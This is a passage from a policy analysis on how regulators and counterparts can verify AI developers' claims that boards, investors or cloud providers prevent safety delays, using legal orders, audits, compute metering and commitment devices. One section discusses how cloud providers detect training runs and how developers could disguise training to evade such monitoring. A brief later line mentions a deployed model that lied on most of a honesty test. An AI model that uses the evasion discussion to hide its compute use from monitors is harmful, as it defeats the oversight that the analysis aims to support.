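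The larger the penalty, the less likely a check has to be to catch a false claim in order to deter it. Suppose a developer would gain $200 million by getting away with a false claim. By the earlier formula, the probability of catching it must be at least *g* / (*g* + *F*), where *g* is the gain and *F* the penalty. With California's $1 million penalty, that is 200/201, or more than 99%. For a developer with $20 billion in worldwide turnover, the largest European fine would be about $600 million, and catching one false claim in four would be enough. These figures are based on the maximum fine and leave out damage to the developer's reputation, which might well cost it more than California's penalty.

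### What a legal order can miss

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers when the company is seeking legal advice, but it doesn't protect the underlying facts. A developer cannot make a board resolution privileged by emailing it to a lawyer, and a contract with a cloud company is not legal advice. If the directors discussed the six-week limit mainly with counsel, however, an authority might obtain the resolution but not the part of the minutes that explains why they passed it.

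Legal privilege has limits that a regulator can use. In EU competition cases, it does not cover advice from a company's in-house lawyers, and the courts may well take the same view under the AI Act. In US courts, a company that relies on legal advice to support its case generally has to disclose the rest of the advice on that subject. If a developer says "our lawyers told us we can't agree to this", the regulator can ask whether it is willing to show the advice, because the statement adds nothing to the claim without it.

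Unwritten understandings leave less evidence. Two executives can agree over dinner that the investor will be unhappy about delays, and no order for documents will produce a record of it. The FTC tried to address this by asking for senior managers' documents about any "agreement or expectation" of exclusivity, since people sometimes mention in an email what they never put in a contract. An authority that can also take testimony should question the developer and the investor separately, before they can compare answers. California's SB 53 also helps a little by protecting certain safety staff who report violations, since one of them might know that the supposed limit does not exist.

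A request can also be too narrow to cover a relevant written agreement. Someone who had asked only for Google's share purchase agreement with Anthropic might never have seen the side letter. It is safer to ask for every agreement between the two companies and their affiliates, including amendments and waivers, and to require a named executive to confirm in writing that the list is complete. The authority can then hold that executive responsible if another letter turns up.

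Full inquiries are far too slow for a dispute about six weeks. The FTC published its report a year after issuing its orders. The CMA opened its Microsoft investigation on December 8, 2023, and decided almost 15 months later. The timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) puts the formal launch only one day before the decision. Even the Google inquiry took 16 weeks from the call for comments to the result, according to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024).

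Contracts can change during an investigation. While the CMA was investigating, Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to OpenAI's nonprofit board meetings and then gave it up. In January 2025 the two companies also loosened Microsoft's exclusive right to supply computing power, a change the CMA cited as a reason for finding no de facto control. They have rewritten their agreement twice since then, so the decision now mostly describes their arrangement in early 2025.

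A request for particular documents can be much faster. The CMA sent Amazon a letter of enquiry on April 8, 2024, and had the terms of Amazon's consultation rights ten days later. A regulator told "our board won't allow it" could likewise demand the resolution, the minutes of the meeting where it passed and the rules for amending it, and still have most of the six weeks left to negotiate.

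## What a counterpart or cloud provider can learn without legal powers

Most counterparts, such as a rival developer or a foreign government, can ask a developer for evidence like the board's resolution but can't force it to hand anything over. In American wage negotiations, by contrast, an employer that says it can't afford a raise may have to prove it.

### Unable or unwilling

In the 1950s, a union at the Truitt Manufacturing Company asked for a raise of 10 cents an hour. The company answered that anything above 2.5 cents would put it out of business. The union asked to have an accountant examine the company's books. When Truitt refused, the union requested full information about its finances. Truitt replied that the information was not pertinent and that the union had no legal right to it.

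The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the duty to bargain in good faith, ordered Truitt to back up its claim. An appeals court refused to enforce the order, but the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the NLRB in *National Labor Relations Board v. Truitt Manufacturing Co.* (1956). Justice Hugo Black wrote that good-faith bargaining requires honest claims, and that an argument "important enough to present in the give and take of bargaining" also needs some proof.

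The NLRB had asked only for "reasonable proof", and the Court said each case would depend on its facts, so the decision did not give unions a general right to see a company's books. Three justices dissented in part. They thought a negotiator can be stubborn and still be honest, so the NLRB should have judged Truitt's conduct as a whole instead of deciding the case on one refusal.

The Court also did not define "inability to pay", as a later court noted in *SDBC Holdings, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board*. The NLRB drew the distinction that still matters most in *Nielsen Lithographing Co* (1991). Nielsen, a printing company, wanted to cut benefits in 1983. Its lawyer told the union that the company was making money but losing business to competitors with lower labor costs, and he supplied supporting charts. The union asked for 14 items, including tax returns, loan documents and a list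 of company cars. Nielsen provided the information that concerned the union's members and refused much of the rest.

The NLRB first ruled for the union, but after a court set that decision aside, the board ruled for Nielsen. It held that an employer has to open its books only if it says that it can't pay now or won't be able to during the contract under negotiation. The board took an employer's claim that it was becoming uncompetitive to mean that it didn't want to pay. A dissenting member would have asked whether the claim was objectively verifiable, but the majority refused to replace the distinction between being unable and being unwilling to pay.

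Courts have no fixed list of phrases that count as a claim of inability. The law firm Barger & Wolen describes a case in which the judges said there were no "magic words" but found that the employer had clearly claimed it couldn't pay. In *Int'l Chemical Workers Union v. NLRB*, a court found that American Polystyrene had clearly claimed it couldn't pay, although the NLRB had let the company withhold its financial documents.

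The *SDBC Holdings* case most closely resembles a constraint claim. A private equity firm owned the employer, the Stella D'oro bakery, and was unwilling to keep funding its losses. The court found in 2013 that the bakery had not broken the law. According to a summary by the legal research service Midpage, an older NLRB decision about parent companies' funding could no longer be relied on after *Nielsen*. A company's claim that "our investor won't pay for this" may therefore count as unwillingness, even if the company has no money of its own.

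### A similar rule for safety talks

No such rule applies to AI safety talks by default, because the duty to bargain in good faith covers employers and unions. No general law obliges a developer to negotiate over a voluntary safety measure. A counterpart would have to get the developer to accept a rule before talks begin. For example, they could agree that anyone who says a principal prevents a concession must either supply reasonable proof within ten days or withdraw the claim.

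The dissenter's test in *Nielsen* would suit this rule better than the majority's, because a claim like "SoftBank told us it would withhold $10 billion" describes a hardship, not an inability, but SoftBank could easily confirm or deny it. The rule should also say who has to prove that a document is confidential. In labor law, the employer has to prove it. The NLRB (2026) reports that Harvard University lost a case in July because it could not prove that a report its police union had requested was confidential.

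Without an agency to enforce the rule, the counterpart's main sanction is to treat an unproven claim as false and say so publicly. The developer may also learn to avoid the rule by changing its wording, as Nielsen's lawyer did when he kept repeating that the company wasn't pleading poverty. Even that would be useful, because a developer that changes "our board won't let us" to "we would rather not" can no longer use the board as an excuse, and the two sides can discuss whether the delay is a good idea.

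### What to ask for

If a developer says that its contract with Google forbids a six-week delay, the counterpart should first ask for the clause, along with the contract's definitions and its rules on waivers. Sharing the clause takes almost no effort and proves its wording, but the clause can mislead without the definitions. For example, a ban on any "material change to the services" might or might not cover a delayed release, depending on how the contract defines those words.

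If the developer considers the contract too sensitive to hand over, the counterpart's outside lawyers can read all of it under a confidentiality agreement and answer a few agreed questions, such as whether any clause requires Google's consent to a delay, who can waive that clause and when it ends. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests something similar for technical secrets, which only part of an audit team would see, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The paper points out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and potential buyers in controlled ways.

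Such a review requires legal fees and perhaps a few days. It keeps a rival developer from learning prices and release dates, which could create antitrust problems for both companies. A government that never holds a copy of the documents is also less likely to have to release them under a freedom of information law. However, the developer decides which documents the lawyers see, so the lawyers should report what they read and what they asked for but did not get.

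A warranty makes the developer pay if its claim is false. The developer could promise that the copy of the contract is complete, that no side letter or waiver changes it, that Google refused consent when asked, and that the developer did not request the limit itself. An honest developer risks little by signing, so a refusal to sign gives some reason to doubt the claim.

The damages have to be large if the counterpart is unlikely to discover a lie. By the earlier formula, if the chance of discovery is one in ten, they must be at least nine times what the developer would gain from a false claim. Courts in the US and elsewhere may refuse to enforce an amount that looks like a punishment instead of a reasonable estimate of the loss, and a regulator would find it hard to estimate the loss from six weeks of missed testing. The developer's lawyers will also try to limit the warranty to what the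 company "knows". Nobody can honestly guarantee a prediction, so the developer could guarantee what an investor has told it but not what the investor will do.

A legal opinion is a formal letter from a law firm. It could state, for example, that the developer's charter doesn't allow managers to agree to a delay without a board vote. The firm risks its reputation and sometimes its money, so it will word the letter carefully, and the counterpart should read it closely. Such letters usually assume that the documents are genuine and complete, and rely on the company's officers for the facts. An opinion that the board must vote also doesn't show how the board would vote. The counterpart should write the question itself. It should also have the firm address the letter to it, because otherwise it may have no right to rely on the opinion.

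### Asking the principal directly

Financial auditors check a company's bank balance by writing to the bank, which replies directly to them. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after two banks in the Philippines said that documents showing €1.9 billion in accounts with them were false. A counterpart should likewise get its answer directly from the director, investor or cloud provider that the developer says limits what it can promise. This takes little more than a letter, although the developer may first have to release that party from a duty of confidentiality.

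The reply shows what the principal is willing to say in its own name. Unlike a contract, it can also cover what the principal would do later, including whether it would waive its rights if the developer asked. But the principal may want the bluff to succeed. An investor in the developer gains if the developer concedes less, and a director may dislike the safety measure. In the French experiment described earlier, most of the third players accepted a small payment to take the blame for someone else's decision.

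The value of a confirmation depends on how often principals support false claims. In the earlier example of 100 developers, suppose the principals of the 40 with a real limit always confirm it. If the principals of the other 60 back the false claim one time in six, 80% of the confirmations are true. If they always back it, a confirmation is no evidence that the limit is real.

The counterpart can make a false confirmation less attractive by asking for a named executive's signature and permission to publish the reply. Google might not mind quietly letting a developer blame it, but it would probably hesitate to say publicly that it opposes six weeks of safety testing. The counterpart can also ask for a waiver instead of an explanation. If Google agrees to waive the clause, it no longer matters whether the clause prevented the delay.

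### Hiring an auditor

An auditor can examine the evidence behind a claim without revealing the details. The idea that AI developers should make claims others can check goes back at least to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Miles Brundage and others. That report mostly concerned whether AI systems were safe, secure, fair and protective of privacy. Brundage and colleagues now want auditors to examine the whole company, including how it makes decisions and uses its computing hardware. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with very rough cost estimates.

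| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see of the company's decisions | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | The company's written statements, an organization chart, interviews with key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | At least several months | Records of decisions, records of how computing power is allocated, interviews across the company | $1 million or more |
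| AAL-3 | Several years | Any decision, as it happens, and internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything, through several independent teams and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year |

A first-level audit would do little to confirm a company's claim that others limit what it can promise, because the auditors largely take the company's word for how it operates. If they reported that the board had capped delays at six weeks, they might only be repeating what a manager had told them.

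At the second level, auditors would look for the resolution, compare it with records of earlier releases, and ask staff how such decisions really get made. That should expose a developer that made up a limit without any documents to support it. It might not expose one that prepared false documents, because the auditors still assume that the company isn't deceiving them. Only the two highest levels try to rule out deliberate deception. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that the third level might be possible by early 2027 if investment began soon, and the fourth by late 2027.

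Even a second-level audit would take longer than a six-week delay. If a developer already has an auditor, the counterpart can propose one extra question for the auditor to answer. Otherwise it can hire an accounting firm to carry out a few agreed steps, such as reading the board's minutes for the past year and listing every decision about the timing of a release. The firm would report what it found without giving an overall opinion. In either case, the request should name investor agreements specifically, since an audit of safety practices might not cover them.

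Developers usually pay their auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to please them. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, limiting staff moves between auditors and developers, and using standard contract terms so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want each finding to lapse when the facts behind it change, so a September finding that the board allows no more than six weeks would lapse if the board changed that limit in October.

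### What a cloud provider can see

A cloud provider can check some of a developer's claims against its own records. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and others proposed that providers help governments oversee AI developers, much as banks help detect money laundering. Providers would protect the models on their computers, keep records, verify what customers say about their use of computing power, and cut off customers that break the rules.

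Counterparts and cloud providers already have many of the records. A provider knows its contract with the developer, the type of chips rented, and the hours it has billed for, which are hard for customers to falsify. It also measures the electricity the chips use and the traffic between them. It normally cannot look at a customer's code or data, and it has no access to the developer's board papers or contracts with other cloud companies.

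Suppose a developer says it stopped training for 30 days on a cluster of 20,000 rented chips. Those chips would provide 14.4 million chip-hours if they ran nonstop. If the provider's meters show only 1 million, the cluster used at most 7% of its capacity, whatever the work was. *Governing Through the Cloud* calls this compute accounting. If the meters show 13 million, the chips were busy, but the total doesn't show whether they were training a model or serving customers.

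Telling the two apart is harder, though they tend to produce different patterns of power use and data traffic. *Governing Through the Cloud* cites research in which software trained on records of more than 3,000 computing jobs distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. But researchers generally ran the jobs in such studies themselves, and a 5% error rate could lead to many false accusations.

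A developer could also disguise its training. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) noted that nobody had systematically tested detection software against customers trying to fool it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) took up that problem two months later, using only measurements that the chips always provide, so that checking does not slow them down. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the electric current that a chip draws, in five-second windows. One of its detectors was built without any examples of training, which would be useful if a developer invents a new way to train. But the recordings come from a single chip, and a cloud provider would have to monitor tens of thousands.

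A more basic problem is that a cloud provider's records cover only its own cloud. Anthropic rents computing power from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, so it could stop training at Amazon and continue at Google, and Amazon's records would correctly show that training had stopped there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that several customers of one provider might secretly be working together. To prove that it had not trained a large model anywhere, a developer would have to account for everything its chips did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could do this without revealing the work, by showing that its declared jobs add up to the full capacity of its data centers. This works only if the developer declares all of its data centers.

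Governments that distrust each other may not trust the same chips to take measurements. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect the raw evidence without chips that both sides trust. For a dispute about one developer's cloud contract, the provider's bills are usually enough evidence.

### Why the provider may not be neutral

Anthropic's prospectus describes Google, Amazon and Microsoft as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to Hindustan Times. Each of these roles gives a provider a different reason to slant its answer.

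As a supplier, Amazon wants to keep a customer worth tens of billions of dollars, and reporting that customer to a regulator could drive it away. As an investor, Amazon shares in whatever the developer gains from a successful bluff. Hindustan Times reports that Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and held an economic stake of roughly 9% before the listing. If a false claim saved Anthropic the $1.7 billion in revenue that a pause might cost it, Amazon's share would be about $150 million. This crude estimate suggests that Amazon would gain little compared with what it could lose if customers and governments stopped trusting its records. Its stake could grow, though, because it also holds notes that could convert into another 11% of Anthropic, and it can waive the 12% cap on its stake.

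As a competitor, Google might welcome a delay at Anthropic, so it has a reason to deny that its contract prevents one. Google would also learn more about its rival's training by monitoring it closely. Anthropic already warns in the prospectus that the cloud companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", and it could reasonably refuse to let them see more.

*Governing Through the Cloud* warned that providers with close ties to developers have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". It recommended outside scrutiny of providers, with spot checks and protection for whistleblowers. A counterpart without legal powers can ask the developer to authorize each of its providers to send computing usage figures directly to an independent auditor. The auditor could add them up and report only the total, so that Google would not learn how much computing Anthropic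 uses at Amazon.

The table shows what each checker can learn about each kind of principal, assuming that the developer cooperates.

| Checker | Claim about the board | Claim about an investor | Claim about a compute provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpart's outside lawyers | Whether a resolution exists and who can change it | Whether the investor has a right of consent, and any funding conditions | Whether the contract forbids the concession |
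| The principal itself | How a director voted, and whether the board would reconsider | Whether it would withhold money, though it may favor the bluff | Whether it would object or waive its rights, though it may be a rival |
| A cloud provider | Nothing | Only its own position, if it is also an investor | Its own contract, bills and metered use, but not those of other providers |
| An auditor at AAL-1 | Mostly what the company says | Little, unless the counterpart adds it to the audit | Mostly what the company says |
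| An auditor at AAL-2 | Records of past decisions, and what staff say about them | The agreements, if the counterpart adds them to the audit | How the developer allocates its computing power, and the contracts if the counterpart adds them |

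## Commitment devices and reputation where proof is missing

A regulator may ask for every document and write to every director and still not know whether a developer's board really will not agree to wait more than 6 weeks. It might then accept 6 weeks for the current model on condition that the developer waits 12 weeks with the next one. The truth of the original claim then matters less than whether the developer will keep its promise.

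### Paying in advance or only after a breach

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways for a country's leaders to make a commitment believable. They can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they don't follow through, for instance by making a public threat that voters would punish them for abandoning. Or they can sink costs by doing something expensive right away, such as mobilizing troops.

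A developer ties its hands by agreeing to pay $500 million if it releases the next model before the 12 weeks are up, which makes an early release less attractive. It sinks costs by spending $50 million on a laboratory for outside testers. That spending doesn't make an early release less attractive, because the money is gone whether the developer waits for the test results or ignores them.

Sunk costs can still show whether a developer sincerely means to keep its promise, but only if being believed is worth more to a sincere developer than to an insincere one. Suppose it is worth $100 million to a sincere developer but only $40 million to an insincere one, which expects people to find out soon. Only the sincere developer would spend $60 million on a laboratory to be believed. But an insincere developer may value being believed more, since it can enjoy the regulator's trust and then release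 early as well. If being believed is worth $150 million to it, it will build the laboratory too, and the regulator won't be able to tell the two apart.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. Fearon acknowledged that the model's reason for ruling out bluffing does not seem to apply in every real case, so a regulator shouldn't treat a penalty clause as proof that the developer will behave.

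*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more kinds of cost. Installment costs come due later whatever happens, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. Reducible costs are paid at once, but the payer can recover them by keeping its word. In Quek's experiments, high costs of any kind made a signal more credible, but low costs did so only if they were recoverable. A refundable deposit is a reducible cost, so even a small one might reassure a regulator, but it shouldn't if the deposit is $1 million and the developer could gain $200 million by breaking its promise.

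### Who can undo each device

The developer could write the promise into its charter. Removing it would then normally require board approval and a majority of stockholder votes, as dropping PBC status does. At Anthropic, the founders could supply the votes, but they would also need the board's approval, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors. Removing the promise would at least take time and leave a public record. But the regulator usually couldn't sue to enforce the charter, because it owns no shares.

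If a developer needs a third party's consent to cancel a commitment, the commitment's reliability depends on whether that party would refuse. OpenAI cannot cancel its 2025 agreement with California unless the attorney general agrees in writing, and he has no shares in OpenAI. An investor with the same right would have a reason to agree if cancelling raised OpenAI's earnings. But an attorney general can lose an election to someone who wants to end the agreement.

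In an escrow, the developer deposits money with a neutral agent, who returns it after the 12 weeks or pays it out if the developer releases the model early. Let *g* be what the developer gains from an early release, *q* the chance that someone detects it, and *B* the deposit. The developer will wait if *q* × *B* is at least *g*, so *B* must be at least *g*/*q*. If *g* is $200 million and *q* is 50%, the deposit must be at least $400 million. The earlier formula for bluffs would require a penalty of only $200 million, because a developer caught bluffing also loses what it gained, whereas one that releases a model early keeps the customers it has won.

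Anthropic has more than enough cash for such a deposit. If the account pays interest, a developer that keeps its promise loses very little. Whoever has authority to instruct the escrow agent can undo the escrow, so the terms should require the regulator's signature for any early refund. The regulator shouldn't receive the forfeited money, or it would profit from finding a breach.

The regulator can also sign a contract with the developer itself, which the developer can't amend alone. If the developer prepares to release early, the regulator can ask a court to order it to wait, so that nobody has to put a price on the missed testing afterwards.

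Such a contract is weaker when two developers promise each other to delay a release. If both later prefer to release, they could cancel the contract without asking the people it was supposed to protect. A government should therefore sign too, and neither developer should be able to leave without its consent.

### When everyone who signed wants out

Suppose a developer promises to pay its largest investor $1 billion if the developer releases its next model before completing 12 weeks of testing. The regulator sees the contract and is reassured. In week 6, a competitor launches a similar model, and releasing immediately would bring the developer an extra $300 million.

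The penalty probably won't prevent this, because the developer can pay the investor to waive the clause. The investor knows it will never collect the $1 billion, since the developer would rather wait than pay it, so it should be willing to accept, say, $20 million for a waiver. That would leave the developer $280 million better off, and neither of them needs the regulator's permission. The investor is in the same position as the man who holds the bet in Schelling's house example. Raising the penalty to $10 billion would make no difference.

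The regulator can judge whether a limit will last by adding up what everyone who must sign the change would gain or lose from dropping it. If the total is positive and they can pay one another, they will probably drop the limit. It lasts only if someone who would lose from the change must consent and won't accept payment to do so. The regulator should also require notice of any amendment, because after a private waiver the original contract still appears intact.

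If a developer says that an investor's consent right prevents it from promising 12 weeks, the regulator can test the claim by offering something that would make both the developer and the investor better off, such as a quicker decision on another matter. If they still refuse, either the offer was too small or the investor's consent was not the real obstacle.

*Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance, Inc* (J. Travis Laster, 2026), a Delaware judge's opinion approving a settlement, shows how consent rights can change after the parties sign the agreement that grants them. Goosehead, an insurance company, needed its founders' consent for large mergers, new lines of business and the hiring of top executives for as long as they held 10% of the shares. In 2022 the company made the founders' thirty-year-old son its chief financial officer, the share price fell by more than 21% in a day, and a stockholder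 sued.

Under the settlement, the founders gave up their veto over hiring and firing executives. They kept other vetoes, but a clause that lawyers call a fiduciary out now lets the board act without their approval if it reasonably determines that its legal duties require this. The founders can still challenge the board's reasons in court, so the board has less freedom than it would without the agreement. Someone who had read only the original agreement would greatly overestimate the founders' power. A counterpart that hears "our investor has a veto" should ask for the latest version of the agreement and look for a fiduciary out.

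### What a Delaware board can promise

A developer may also claim that Delaware law doesn't let its board bind itself. This claim had some support for a few months in 2024.

Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law puts the board in charge of a company's business, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The day before the investment bank Moelis & Company began trading publicly, it signed an agreement requiring its board to get founder Ken Moelis's written consent for eighteen kinds of decision. Laster (2024), in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, held that these requirements together violated section 141(a). With so many of them in place, he wrote, "the Board is not really a board." He added that Moelis could have obtained most of what he wanted through the charter.

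The company had argued that every contract limits a board to some extent, so a court that struck down this one would have to strike down all of them. An exclusive supply contract, for instance, stops a company from buying elsewhere. Laster replied that courts can tell an ordinary commercial contract from a governance arrangement. *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company*, a summary of the decision by the law firm Potter Anderson, lists seven signs of a governance arrangement. For example, the other party is usually an insider, there is no clear commercial exchange, and the company finds it hard to end the agreement.

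Delaware's legislature responded within months with *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*. The act added section 122(18), which lets a company agree with its stockholders to restrict its own actions or to seek someone's consent before it acts. The section took effect on August 1, 2024, and also covers earlier contracts, except in lawsuits that were pending or finished by that date.

The Moelis case was one of those lawsuits, so it continued under the old law. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's decision. Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss (2026), in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, explain that the stockholder had sued too late, after waiting nine years. The delay would not have mattered if the founder's rights had been void from the start. But the company could lawfully have put those rights in its charter, so the court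 held that they were at most voidable, meaning valid until someone successfully challenges them. The court did not decide whether the rights violated section 141(a).

A stockholder agreement can give an investor a valid veto that the charter never mentions, so a counterpart that finds nothing in the charter should still ask for these agreements. The charter can, however, override such an agreement or deny the company the power to sign one.

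The veto may still not be final. According to the official explanation in the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 313* (2024), directors keep their ordinary legal duties under the new section, even when they decide whether to perform or breach the contract. The section allows remedies against the company but not against its directors, and a court can still refuse to enforce a contract that involved a breach of duty. If a board believed a model was dangerous and an investor's veto blocked a delay, the directors could consider breaking the contract and letting the company face the claim.

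A regulator normally isn't a stockholder, so section 122(18) doesn't cover its contracts. The legislature explained that companies can still make similar agreements with outsiders under their general power to contract. Section 141(a) might limit some of these agreements, though. A court would probably uphold a promise to wait 12 weeks, because it leaves the board free to decide nearly everything else and Laster left open whether a smaller set of restrictions than Moelis's would be lawful. A permanent right for the regulator to veto every release would be riskier, and the developer should put that right in its charter as well as in the contract.

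### Promising before the promise costs much

Directors can approve a demanding promise more easily if it is unlikely to take effect soon. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise to give away a share of any extremely large future profits. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above 10%. In one example, a company that made a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when world output was $268 trillion, would owe about $488 billion for that year.

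O'Keefe and colleagues think directors would not breach their duties by promising so much, because American courts judge a decision by what directors could expect when they made it. If the company has only a 1% chance of ever earning such profits, the promise costs it less than $1 billion in present value. They compare the promise with stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at about $100 million. The options later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax. They could be considered reasonable pay in 2005 only because they weren't certain to become worth that much.

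The same argument applies to a promise to hold back any future model that crosses a stated danger threshold. A developer that says its duty to stockholders forbids such a promise would have to explain why the promise is harder to justify than giving away $488 billion.

Unfortunately, the developer would have reason to break such a promise only once it took effect. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a company might find loopholes, shift its profits through accounting or refuse to pay, and they admit that their profit-sharing clause probably can't solve this alone. They suggest that companies start paying small amounts before their profits become extraordinary, to show that they intend to be bound and to test the arrangement. A regulator could likewise ask for a one-week delay on the next ordinary model, under the same contract and with the same testers. If the developer disputes even that delay,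 the regulator learns, before a dangerous model arrives, that the promise may not hold.

### What a good reputation is worth

Where no device is available, a promise depends on how much the developer wants people to trust it later. Let *v* be the value of being trusted for one period, such as a year. Let *d* be the weight the developer gives to next year compared with this year, and *q* the chance that others detect a breach. If they do, suppose that they never trust the developer again. It then loses *v* in every later year, which is worth

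*d* × *v* + *d*² × *v* + … = *d* × *v* / (1 − *d*)

today. The developer keeps its promise if the one-off gain from breaking it, *g*, is small enough:

*g* ≤ *q* × *d* × *v* / (1 − *d*).

The table shows the largest gain the developer would resist when *v* = 1.

| Weight on next year (*d*) | Certain detection | 50% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
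| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If trust is worth $100 million a year, a developer that is sure someone would notice will turn down a gain of up to $900 million if it is patient (*d* = 0.9), but only up to $100 million if it is impatient (*d* = 0.5).

People also forgive, which makes reputation a weaker deterrent. If the patient developer expected to regain everyone's trust after four years, the largest gain it would give up to keep its promise would fall from $900 million to about $310 million.

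A race between developers lowers *d*, because a company cares less about its reputation in five years if it may not exist by then. Suppose a developer would give next year a weight of 0.95 if it were sure to survive. The formula then gives a limit of 19 times *v*. If the developer sees a 40% chance each year of failing or losing the race for good, *d* falls to 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, and the limit falls to about 1.3 times *v*. A developer will also care less about its future reputation if it expects the winner to become so powerful that it no longer needs anyone's trust.

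A race also raises *g*, since releasing early might decide who wins. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models a way to reduce this effect. If all the companies promise to donate part of any extreme profits, they compete for a smaller prize. How much smaller depends on how much each company cares about the causes that would receive the money.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test of how far reputation can back a promise. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached certain dangerous capabilities before specified safeguards were in place. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

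Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* collects the reasons people at Anthropic gave. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments.

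Karnofsky has a point. If a company must pause when its own test shows danger, a stricter promise gives it more reason to find that the model is safe. Having outsiders run the test would deal with that problem, but not with Kaplan's worry about competitors.

In Gallagher's quotations, neither man blamed a board, an investor or a compute provider. Gallagher also cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and compute providers would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced their returns. Anthropic did drop its pledge, but it is much less clear that they were right about the cause, since competition might have led Anthropic to drop it even if every investor had been willing to wait.

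Nobody outside Anthropic had to agree to the change. The 2024 version of the policy let the board amend it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the pledge depended almost entirely on reputation. The change was public, so *q* was 1, but Anthropic does not seem to have lost much by it. Its revenue kept growing fast, and investors bought its shares eagerly in November. Perhaps most customers care far more about the quality of the models than about the pledge. Some may also think better of a company that openly changes a promise and explains why than of one that secretly breaks it. Anthropic might have grown faster with the pledge, but any loss was too small to see in its sales.

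Anthropic's partial pause in August showed that a developer may pause without having promised to. But Anthropic decided for itself what to stop and for how long, and a counterpart could not have counted on the pause beforehand.

### Promises that shrink when the law applies

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Gallagher reports that, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a much thinner Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new framework defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

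OpenAI did something similar in May 2026. Its Frontier Governance Framework, written for SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, is weaker than its Preparedness Framework, according to Not For Private Gain. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to stop development when a model reaches a "critical" level of capability in areas such as cyberattacks. The newer framework omits this promise. It also applies mostly to models that OpenAI offers to the public, while the older one also covers models used inside the company. The newer framework states only that the company "may solicit and obtain input", and doesn't commit OpenAI to working with outside evaluators.

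Each company's legal framework shows which promises it was willing to be penalised for breaking, and a counterpart should be reluctant to rely on the rest. The differences between the legal and voluntary frameworks don't prove that either company plans to break its broader promises, since lawyers would advise almost any client to leave discretionary matters out of a document that carries fines. A counterpart can ask the developer to move a particular promise into the legal framework, but SB 53 lets the developer change that framework later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

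OpenAI's record under the Preparedness Framework is mixed. Not For Private Gain credits it with pausing some training and testing as its model Astra approached the critical level in cyber capabilities. But OpenAI had said it would update the framework before any model reached that level, because the existing version describes no safeguards for such models. It announced in August that an update was coming, then classed Astra as critical on September 1, 2026. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not yet made the update.

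The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was about what OpenAI's promise meant. OpenAI treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, which critics said should have triggered safeguards against misaligned (unintended) behavior. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods. Gallagher reports that two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording unambiguous. No independent body could settle the question before the release.

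Vague wording lowers *q* in the reputation formula even when all the facts are public, because a developer loses little trust if people can't agree that it broke its word. Google, for example, promised new safety evaluations after any "material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google at first told the Midas Project, the watchdog group behind Gallagher's article, that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, but later said it had carried out additional ones. A precise number doesn't necessarily prevent such disagreement. In August 2025, xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the rule didn't apply to coding models.

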